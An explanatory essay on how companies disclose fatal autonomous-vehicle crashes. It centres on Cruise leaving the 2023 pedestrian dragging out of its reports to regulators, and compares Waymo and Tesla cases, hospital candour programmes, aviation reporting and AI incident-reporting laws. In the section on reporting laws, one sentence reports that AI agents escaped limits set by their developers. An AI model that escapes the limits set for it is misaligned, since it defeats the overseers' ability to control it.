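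Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* describes a more critical analysis by Carnegie Mellon researchers, who found that the car had several chances to avoid her. Neither analysis excuses the car's second movement, which Cruise left out.

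### From the crash to the first briefings

Because the Nissan had left the scene, early news stories blamed the robotaxi. The fire department's announcement said a woman had been pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle and didn't mention another car. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting her but ended before the robotaxi dragged her. Staff gathered in an online "war room", where they soon focused almost entirely on correcting the news stories. Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco at the time, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege".

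Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a line telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. They did not yet know this was false. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled, but his pictures went into a database that nobody opened until after 5 a.m. A 45-second video of the car dragging the pedestrian was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone to it until 6:28.

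At 3:45 a.m., the company's director of systems integrity wrote in the war room's chat that the car had moved forward another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under it at the time, and the director replied that he believed so. Managers discussed the dragging at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45. More than 100 employees had heard about it before the briefings for officials began later that morning.

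Senior leaders decided at the 6:45 meeting not to change the public statement. According to one person Quinn Emanuel interviewed, they thought editing it would damage the company's credibility. The head of communications also wanted to avoid another round of news stories. Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, along with a clip that ended at the moment of impact.

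Cruise's effort to correct the press explains much of what went wrong with the regulators. Reporters were wrong about which car hit the woman first, and staff wanted to establish that it was the Nissan. What the Cruise car did afterwards seemed irrelevant to that correction, so staff left it out of the talking points they then took to government officials. But regulators also have to decide whether the rest of the fleet is safe to leave on the road, and for that decision it mattered more that the Cruise car had dragged the woman 20 feet than that the Nissan had hit her first.

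Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing record a company lawyer's view that the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". The group prepared an explanation in case the agency asked, but otherwise planned to play the full video without explaining the movement. At 10:30 a.m. the engineer tried to play it from his home computer, but a poor connection kept freezing the picture or blanking it out. Two attendees recalled that he also paused the video at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging during the briefing.

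During the questions, someone remarked that a car should never move while a pedestrian is trapped beneath it. Accounts differ on whether the engineer or a NHTSA official said this first, and the remark was probably about the rescue. Cruise's staff did not mention that their car had moved with the pedestrian trapped beneath it.

An hour later, Cruise briefed the California DMV and the highway patrol in the same way, again with a bad connection. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered the video being shown in full, but the DMV's officials and one Cruise employee did not. A forensic check of the engineer's computer could not determine whether the full video had been shown.

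At 3:30 p.m. he played the full video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials without any trouble. They noticed the car's second movement, had him replay the video up to half a dozen times, and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Cruise's staff said yes. The video could convey the dragging to people who were able to watch it. The plan to rely on it failed because it required a working internet connection and officials who did not look away in shock, and the company had no spoken or written account to fall back on.

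| Audience | Video on October 3 | What Cruise said that day about the dragging | When the audience received the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Cut out before the dragging | Nothing | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
| DMV and highway patrol | Disputed | Nothing | October 13 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | None; Cruise says it offered, the official says it did not | Nothing | October 19 |
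| City transport, police and fire officials | Full, played repeatedly | Confirmed it when asked | Watched it on October 3 |
| Reporters | A clip ending at the impact | That the car stopped at once | – |

### The written reports

Cruise still had to file a written report with NHTSA within a day. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted it. His superiors changed "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her, and none of them raised the dragging. NHTSA's instructions asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but some employees believed the report only had to cover the collision.

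A second report was due ten days after the crash. The paralegal asked colleagues for news of the incident, particularly of the pedestrian. One replied that there was none, meaning news of her medical condition, but the paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident. He refiled the earlier account with a note that there were no updates. By then, after Cruise declined to comment, Forbes had published a local politician's statement that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise first included the dragging in a written report to NHTSA in early November, at GM's urging.

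### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same afternoon and played it to the city, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. But one interviewee had heard that a colleague who attended the DMV briefing said afterwards that "we dodged a bullet". The firm reasoned that relief after the meeting did not prove Cruise had planned to mislead the DMV.

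The finding needs some caution because Cruise and GM were the law firm's clients, and the firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion, but both could be right, because the charge concerned the written report and the best evidence of good faith concerns the video. Cruise settled through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors do not pursue the charge as long as the company meets the terms, so the evidence on intent never went to trial.

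Regulators had reason to distrust Cruise whether or not its staff deliberately hid the dragging. Hiding it would have shown a lack of integrity. But if more than 100 people knew about it and the company still could not get it into a report, nobody could rely on Cruise's reports, even if the people who wrote them were honest.

### Suspension and penalties

At a meeting on October 16, a DMV official told Cruise's staff that the company had misled the department. A highway patrol official later said his side felt "punked". Also on October 16, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, covering this crash and three other incidents.

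The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 on two grounds. The car's behaviour suggested that the rest of the fleet might not respond safely to an incident involving a pedestrian, and Cruise had hindered the department in judging whether its cars were safe by not disclosing the second movement. The second ground treats nondisclosure as a danger to the public, and the preceding three weeks support that view. On October 3, Cruise's engineers had raised the question of grounding the fleet until they could write a quick fix, but the chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. Driverless Cruise cars therefore stayed on California's roads for three more weeks, while the DMV had the power to stop them but lacked a full account of the crash.

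Cruise then paused its driverless cars nationwide and recalled all 950 of them. By November 2, it had an update that would have kept the car still. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). The consent order lasts at least two years and includes quarterly meetings with the agency. The criminal case added a $500,000 fine and three years of obligations, including annual reports to prosecutors.

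These sums are small next to the roughly $10 million that Cruise paid the victim, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). Losing its permits probably hurt the company far more, since it could no longer sell driverless rides in its home city. The chief executive resigned, Cruise cut about a quarter of its workforce, and GM closed the business in December 2024.

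### The death in Dallas

Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone on August 4, 2026, after carrying nearly 150,000 people from a waiting list, according to its *From the road* (2026). Three days later, just after 11:30 p.m., a man who had left a store with a companion stepped into Maple Avenue away from a crosswalk. An SUV travelling at about 35 mph in a 30-mph zone struck him from behind and threw him about 30 feet into the oncoming lane.

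*Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault* (Templeton, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the robotaxi did, based on statements by Waymo and the police. The car was travelling at 24 mph when it detected the man about 150 feet, or a little over four seconds, ahead. It slowed in case he crossed into its lane. It was down to 5 mph when he hit its left rear side, and it stopped immediately. He died in hospital. Templeton thinks contact with a car moving at 5 mph is unlikely to have been the main cause of the fatal injuries, which is a reasonable inference from the speeds but not a medical finding.

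Templeton also concluded that there was little the car could reliably have done. Although it needs only 28 feet of hard braking to stop from 24 mph, there were vehicles beside and behind it, and people often step into a road and then step back.

A day after the crash, FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* included Waymo's condolences and reported that its car was empty, had slowed and was hit on the left rear. The speeds and distances came out over the next few days. The SUV's driver had stayed at the scene and cooperated with the police, who said that nobody was at fault. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, praised Waymo as very transparent. Neither Alvarez nor Templeton, both writing within days of the death, mentioned any move by a regulator to stop or restrict Waymo's cars.

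Early praise for a company's openness is weak evidence that it was open. When Cruise briefed NHTSA on the morning after its crash, officials thanked the company for contacting them so quickly and remarked that the video was worth a thousand words. They had not yet seen the part that showed the dragging. Templeton saw no sign that Waymo was hiding a mistake, but he adds that there usually is no sign until the mistake comes out.

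### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo had faced a harder test of disclosure that January, when one of its cars hit a child and no other vehicle was to blame. On January 23, a nine-year-old got out of a car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and ran into the street from between stopped vehicles. The Waymo braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

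Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day. It published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, after NHTSA had indicated that it would investigate. According to the post, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. The post adds that, according to Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

Waymo's blog post calls the child a "young pedestrian" and does not mention the school. NTSB investigators placed the crash in a school zone with a 25-mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a zone with a 15-mph limit, and KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that it happened during morning drop-off. A parent judging whether 17 mph was slow enough would want to know these details. Omitting them from a blog post is much less serious than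 omitting a dragging from a federal report, but Waymo similarly chose the facts that favoured its car.

Two federal agencies investigated Waymo even though it had disclosed the crash promptly. NHTSA opened its investigation on January 28, five days after the crash, and the NTSB began its own. NHTSA had taken two weeks to open one after the Cruise crash. Waymo kept operating in the area, and neither agency began its inquiry by accusing the company of withholding facts.

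### Whether disclosure explains the outcomes

The record partly supports the view that Cruise lost its permits because it hid something and that Waymo kept operating because it did not. The federal penalty and the criminal fine both punished incomplete reporting, so full reports would have avoided them. The DMV also does not seem to have been looking for a reason to act. On the day after the crash, its director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss expanding the fleet. Relations broke down when his staff concluded that Cruise had not told them everything.

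The suspension is harder to attribute to Cruise's incomplete disclosure, because the DMV also cited the way the car behaved. Even if Cruise had described the dragging at 11:30 a.m. on October 3, the DMV might well have suspended the permits that week, because the car had driven on with a woman underneath it and the fleet ran the same software. Candour could have changed what Cruise had to do to regain the permits. Cruise had a software fix within a month, but no update could show that its next report would be complete. The DMV required the company to explain why it had not shared everything at the start before it would consider lifting the suspension.

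Dallas is an even weaker test of disclosure. The Waymo had slowed to about 5 mph and dragged no one, so the company had nothing comparable to hide and could easily disclose facts that cleared the car. The SUV's driver had also stayed at the scene, whereas the driver in San Francisco had fled, and the first headlines blamed the robotaxi. Those headlines prompted Cruise's campaign to correct the press, and Waymo never faced similar coverage.

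Cruise also had worse relations with officials before its crash. Its staff saw San Francisco's transport agency as a public adversary and worried that it would leak the video. But Waymo's record in Dallas was not perfect either. In June, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reported that a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion.

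Disclosure explains the fines and probably much of the lasting damage to Cruise, but not why the Dallas death drew little reaction. A better test would be a case in which an operator promptly reported a serious fault of its own. The Santa Monica case comes closest, but the child's injuries were minor, and the NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

### What a first report needs

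NHTSA's phrase "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash" is a good outline for a first report. The account should follow the car to its final stop and state the worst known fact plainly near the top. Regulators want other details early too. On the morning of October 3, NHTSA emailed Cruise to ask how the car moved before and after the impact, what path the system had predicted for the pedestrian, and whether the system or remote staff could tell that someone was trapped. The report should also state whether the automated system was driving, who was hurt, and whether other cars run the same software.

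None of this takes long to write. By 7 a.m. on October 3, Cruise knew enough to send everyone something like this:

> A human-driven Nissan hit a woman and threw her into our car's path. Our car hit her, stopped, then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath. We do not yet know why it moved or which injuries it caused. Our other cars run the same software, and we will tell you by noon whether we are stopping them.

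This version still corrects the press reports, since it begins with the Nissan. It also respects the victim's privacy. Cruise's chief executive had reportedly not wanted to show her injuries to the media. That is a decent reason to withhold a video, but it doesn't justify leaving out a sentence about what happened.

The operator should list the cause, the fault and its car's share of the injuries as unknown until someone has investigated them. Cruise's talking points for NHTSA included a statement that it had not identified a fault in the car's response. Thirteen hours after the crash, this meant little more than that the company was still looking, but it could easily have been mistaken for a finding. The operator should also save claims about what a human driver would have done for a later report that includes the model behind them, so that others can check the assumptions.

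A first report will often contain mistakes, so it should include a notice that it may be corrected. In July 2026, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo. Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, covers the movements of everyone involved, the state of the automated system, the injuries and the rule that required the report in two paragraphs. It ends with a notice that Waymo may supplement or correct it.

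A notice like that is useful only if someone is responsible for acting on it. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer or safety chief and a regulatory lawyer approve every report, and that Cruise amend its reports as it learned more. The people approving a report need to hear from whoever was at the scene or watching remotely within hours of the crash. At Cruise, nobody interviewed the remote operators until more than a week after the crash, although one recalled being able to see and hear the bumps.

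The operator should send a correction as soon as it learns something that would change a reader's understanding of the crash, without waiting for the next filing date. The correction should identify the wrong statement and go to everyone who received the earlier version, including reporters. For scheduled updates, it is too vague to ask colleagues whether there is any news, as Cruise's paralegal did. He could have sent them the first report and asked whether every sentence in it was still true and whether anything was missing.

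## Weighing openness against secrecy

Cruise suffered serious consequences for leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, but one case does not show that openness usually works out better than secrecy. We know about Cruise because it was caught, while companies that keep such secrets never become case studies. Hospitals provide better evidence because medical errors are common enough for researchers to measure what happens after hospitals admit them.

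### Hospitals that admit their errors

Before 2001, the University of Michigan Health System usually assigned a malpractice claim to a defence lawyer, and a committee later decided whether to settle or go to trial. In July 2001 it began to investigate each claim first. If its risk managers found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation; otherwise, it explained its reasons and defended the claim.

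Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, compared the six years before the programme with the period after February 2003, when it was fully running. The rates are monthly, per 100,000 outpatient visits and hospital discharges.

| | Before | After | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new claims | 7.03 | 4.52 | 0.64 (0.44–0.95) |
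| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | 0.35 (0.22–0.58) |
| Other claims | 4.90 | 3.77 | 0.77 (0.52–1.14) |

Chance could explain the decline in claims that never became lawsuits, because the confidence interval includes 1, but it can't easily explain the fall in lawsuits. The health system's average cost per lawsuit also fell from $405,921 to $228,308, and the median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95.

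A before-and-after comparison can't separate the programme's effect from that of other changes in the same years. Michigan had capped some damages in 1994 and made patients give six months' notice before suing, and claims against physicians across the state fell between 2000 and 2007. In the programme's favour, the health system's own claim rate was flat from 1995 to 2001 and fell only after the programme began. But without a comparison with similar hospitals that kept the old approach, nobody can tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The programme also combined honesty with compensation, so the figures can't show what honesty alone would have achieved.

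*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that had such programmes with trends at similar hospitals that did not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, other outcomes did not change significantly, and nothing got worse at any of them. PSNet's page of the same title calls this the most robust analysis so far, because earlier ones had no control group. It supports a more modest conclusion than the Michigan figures do, that hospitals can admit errors without paying more overall but shouldn't count on paying much less.

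Pennsylvania's experience was less encouraging. *Breaking the Silence*, an article on nurses in Saudi Arabia that reviews earlier research, reports that claims per 1,000 admissions stayed the same after a 2002 state law meant to improve disclosure. Disclosed claims settled for much more than undisclosed ones. Hospitals may have been more likely to disclose the worst injuries, which cost more anyway, but a patient who knows what went wrong can also bargain harder.

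All of these studies count claims and costs, which measure trust only indirectly, since a patient may decide not to sue because the hospital has earned some trust or because the payment was large enough. The number of incidents that Michigan staff reported to risk managers is a closer measure. It rose from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year to 15,650 in 2008, even though the reports now went to a programme that admitted fault. Part of this reporting habit was older, since reports had already risen from 360 to 2,622 between 1998 and 2000.

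The hospitals were also open with patients and families, not with newspapers. An operator that copied Michigan would begin by giving the dead person's family a full explanation, and an offer of compensation if the operator was at fault. Even this is hard to do reliably. *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) reports that after 25 years of effort, patients often still receive far less information than they want. Britain and Australia have made candour a legal duty, which can make hospitals more consistent but may also lead them to treat disclosure as a formality.

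### Companies that break their own bad news

Psychologists call revealing one's own wrongdoing before somebody else does "stealing thunder", with or without an apology. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments on the practice, using stories about a politician or a doctor. In the main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read that an anti-corruption politician's team had taken money from a banned donor and returned it. Some heard this from an oversight committee and others from the politician. In some versions he also explained why he was coming forward, or how his team had found the donation.

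Across the six experiments, adding either explanation made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, confession improved perceived integrity but not perceived ability. This result is useful to an operator in the first days after a death, when the operator can explain how it found a problem even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

Experiments on companies give less consistent results. In *Softening the blow* (2013), Fennis and Stroebe found that companies benefited from disclosing their own bad news only if they already had a poor reputation. In *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, companies with a good reputation were trusted more after disclosing than companies with a bad one. The two results are compatible because a company with a bad reputation can gain more from disclosing and still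 end up less trusted. The Dutch participants also reacted better when a company itself disclosed that its product had caused harm than when others exposed it, although experimenters disagree about whether self-disclosure helps more after product harm or after immoral conduct.

Confession can also look like a tactic. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that it worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. Waymo took some risk of seeming tactical when it titled its account of hitting the child in Santa Monica *A commitment to transparency and road safety*.

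These experiments mostly compare confession with exposure, but a company tempted to stay quiet hopes nobody will find out. Suppose that confessing would reduce public trust in Larkway, the imaginary robotaxi company, by six points, and that exposure by a newspaper would reduce it by ten. If the chance of exposure is p, silence reduces trust by 10p points on average, so it does less damage than confession whenever p is below 0.6. But p is usually high after a fatal crash, because police, witnesses, the family's lawyers and the company's own staff all know something, and the car has recorded the event. The calculation also leaves out the risk to other people, who go on sharing the road with Larkway's cars if the company stays quiet about a fault.

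A company can keep most of the public's trust even when its silence about a fatal crash is exposed. The 2016 Florida crash happened 11 days before Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, sold $2 billion of shares. Fortune (2016) reported that the offering documents didn't mention the crash, which federal authorities made public about six weeks after the sale. Musk said the crash was not "material" to investors. Public opinion barely changed in polls taken that July, so the delay seems to have done little damage to trust in Tesla.

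### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Secrecy cost Tesla more in a later case, though how much more is uncertain. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Tahoe then struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

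The car had made a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras detected. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui used court records to trace what happened to it. The car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers right after the crash, received confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion, which is routine. Testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team indicated that someone had probably deleted the server copy too. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with that testimony.

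About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that a Tesla lawyer had arranged. A technician gave him a thumb drive of data and said the data was corrupted. The technician later swore he had never switched on the computer holding the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

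The plaintiffs tried for years to get the snapshot from Tesla and failed. In 2024 they recovered the computers from the Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who found the data within minutes on a laptop. His reconstruction showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead, a distance covered in under two seconds at 62 mph. The car had also detected a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the parked truck.

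Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the snapshot was "amazingly helpful" because it showed that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car failed to warn its driver that the road was ending. If Tesla was right, the company had gone five years without its best evidence and had given the plaintiffs a second grievance to put before the jury.

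In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

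Tesla's request for a new trial called the data dispute an "irrelevant issue", but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. No one can separate that effect from the rest of the case, which included the charge that Tesla let Autopilot run on a road it was not designed for. The snapshot was also nearly absent from the case, since the plaintiffs had been preparing for trial without it. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today, which would lower p in Larkway's terms.

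Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In its July *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the court to reverse the judgment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief from three state attorneys general asking the court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

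The public knows about the snapshot because the plaintiffs turned down a confidential settlement. Other families have understandably accepted such settlements, which can compensate them quickly but keep the public from learning what a trial would have revealed. In September 2026, Tesla settled a suit over the death of a driver whose Model S, on Autopilot, hit a parked fire truck in California in 2023. The terms are secret, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

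### Reasons for holding back

Lawyers have good reason to fear admissions, though the hospital studies suggest that the fear is exaggerated. *How to tell the crisis* describes their conflict with crisis-communication teams as well established. An operator can report what its car did without admitting legal negligence, and plaintiffs can demand the car's records in court anyway. Legislatures can reduce the risk further. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* summarises research by Ho and Liu on laws in 36 states that keep doctors' apologies out of evidence. Malpractice payments were 13 percent lower where such laws existed, although those states may have differed in other ways. A robotaxi company can't assume that a law written for doctors protects it. If openness raises some settlements, part of the increase will be money the company owed.

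An unfinished investigation is a better reason to withhold information, at least from the public. Selective publication can influence witnesses and commit a company to a theory. The NTSB dropped Tesla from its inquiry into the 2018 Mountain View crash for releasing information before investigators had vetted it. These risks justify only a delay in publishing, and they give an operator no reason to keep anything from the investigators, who need the recordings before software updates or routine deletion destroy them.

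An operator should ask the family before releasing video of a death, because the privacy at stake belongs to the victim and the family, who may not want the public to watch it. The family may also want the facts made public, as Neima Benavides did after her sister died. A company is protecting itself when it cites a family's privacy to refuse that family's request for the data.

Disclosure rules should separate data that could expose trade secrets from data that is less revealing. Kelley (2025), in *Why companies don't share AV crash data*, reports that self-driving companies rarely share the data that would make the cars safer, mostly because they have little incentive to. Kelley also reports that the data could be both a company asset and a public good. Raw sensor logs and planning software might help a competitor. A car's speed, its path and the injuries it caused would reveal much less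 about how the software works. A company can give the logs to a regulator in confidence and publish the speed, path and injury data.

Early facts sometimes turn out to be wrong or incomplete. After the 2026 Texas crash, the driver said Autopilot was on, but Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators found he had overridden it. Anyone who had relied on his account to blame Autopilot would have had to retract the claim. An operator can leave the cause open and also give the source of each fact. The statement "The driver says Autopilot was on, and we have not checked the car's data" would have remained true after the investigators' finding.

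### How aviation keeps the reporter secret

American aviation has used secrecy to get more information about hazards. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

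The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports for the FAA. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System takes accounts of near misses and mistakes from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, return the part of the form that identifies the sender, and add accounts of the hazard to a public database.

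The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot sent a report within ten days. That gives pilots a selfish reason to be honest, and people have filed more than two million reports. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so it would not have shielded anyone at Cruise after the San Francisco crash. It is useful for revealing near misses before someone dies. Under a similar system, a remote operator who had seen a robotaxi creep forward after a minor collision could have reported it without first persuading a manager.

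Copying the system for AI would be difficult. There are thousands of airline pilots, but a city may have only one robotaxi operator, so even an anonymous report could identify the company and perhaps the shift. The number of voluntary reports is also a bad measure of danger because it rises when staff feel safe to speak, as may have happened in Michigan's hospitals. An operator with very few reports may have employees who are afraid to file them.

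### What the law makes companies report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended systems for reporting harm from AI after release, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. The case for making reports compulsory grew stronger in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had escaped the limits set for them. Mackenzie Arnold, policy director at the legal research institute LawAI, said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" (LawAI, 2026). Four sets of rules show how differently lawmakers have approached reporting.

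| Rule | Who reports what | To whom and how fast | What the public sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Named companies: deaths and other listed crashes involving automation | NHTSA, within five days for serious crashes | Crash records, sometimes without the written account | In force since 2021, amended in 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI: serious incidents | National authorities, within 10 days for a death and 15 for most other incidents | No general right to see reports | Original start August 2026; Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules |
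| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models: critical safety incidents | State emergency office, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models: safety incidents | A state office, within 72 hours | Yearly reports from that office | Signed December 2025, effective January 2027 |

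Only NHTSA's order would reliably require a report when a robotaxi kills a pedestrian. The EU approves vehicles mostly under separate rules, so Article 73 would not normally apply. SB 53 covers deaths that result from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), from a developer losing control of its model, or from a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's law, like SB 53, concerns the most advanced models. Bommasani and colleagues had advised lawmakers to set reporting thresholds according to what they want to achieve, and the thresholds in these two state laws suit rare disasters better than single deaths.

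Article 73 deals sensibly with two reasons for withholding information. A provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later, so it needn't wait for the investigation to end. It also must not change the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause before it informs the authorities. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, on which the reporting duty depends, until no later than December 2027 for many systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

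Under SB 53, companies' reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The yearly summaries may list the kinds of incident that occurred without naming the developers responsible. Aviation reporting systems withhold the name of the person who reports a hazard so that everyone can learn about it. Withholding the company's name may encourage fuller reports and keep security weaknesses from attackers, but it also means people can't lower their trust in the developer responsible without distrusting all developers.

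NHTSA publishes far more, but its data are still hard to use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, tried to compare driverless cars with human drivers using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes how the researchers first had to remove hundreds of redundant records, as well as incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or there was no real crash. They judged that people would probably have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Until the 2025 amendment, a car that scraped its underside entering a parking lot counted as a crash. The new threshold is closer to the one for human drivers, but it makes the earlier and later figures harder to compare.

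Waymo voluntarily provides mileage data that the crash-reporting order does not require, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could calculate its crash rate, which was favourable. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Zoox, another robotaxi company, was involved in ten recorded crashes serious enough for a police report, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is a high rate without knowing its mileage.

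## Investigating what part the AI played

A crash report can show that automation was on when someone died without showing that it contributed to the death. NBC Bay Area reporter Bigad Shaban has pointed out that federal crash data do not record who was at fault. A tally of deaths "involving" driverless cars can therefore include deaths in which the car did nothing wrong, and people who hear only the tally may lose trust without good reason. If a company or the police clear the car too quickly, people may keep trusting a dangerous system.

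### Sorting a death

An investigator should first find out whether the system was driving, using the car's records and not just the driver's word. If it was, the next question is whether the victim would have lived had the system worked properly and everything else about the crash stayed the same. The system contributed if the victim would probably have lived, and was merely present if the victim would still have died. A system that contributed was the main cause if the death did not also depend on a serious failure by anyone else. That means the other road users behaved as a driver there should expect, and no human supervisor missed a fair chance to step in.

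Whether the system contributed to a death is a separate question from whether the car broke a traffic rule or whether a competent, attentive human driver would have avoided the death. A car can obey every rule and still kill a jaywalker whom most drivers would have avoided. A car stopped illegally in a bus lane may have no effect on a crash that happens around it. A car with laser sensors may fail to detect something that no human could have seen, and that failure still contributed to the death if a working system would have saved the victim.

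In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, and one of those cars ran into the back of an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car and a dog died. According to Shaban, federal records made this the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. But the Waymo was clearly only present. It was stopped in traffic and broke no rule, and a human driver in its place could have done nothing to prevent the crash.

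The first reports of a death in Vallejo, California, did not answer most of these questions. At about 2:35 a.m. on October 22, 2026, a Tesla travelling at 70 mph on Interstate 80 hit a 71-year-old man who was reportedly crossing the freeway on foot. The driver told police he was using Full Self-Driving, according to *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026). Dashcam video showed the car braking and steering left before it hit the man. At least one other vehicle then hit him and drove on. Police did not cite the Tesla's driver at the scene, but did not rule out charges.

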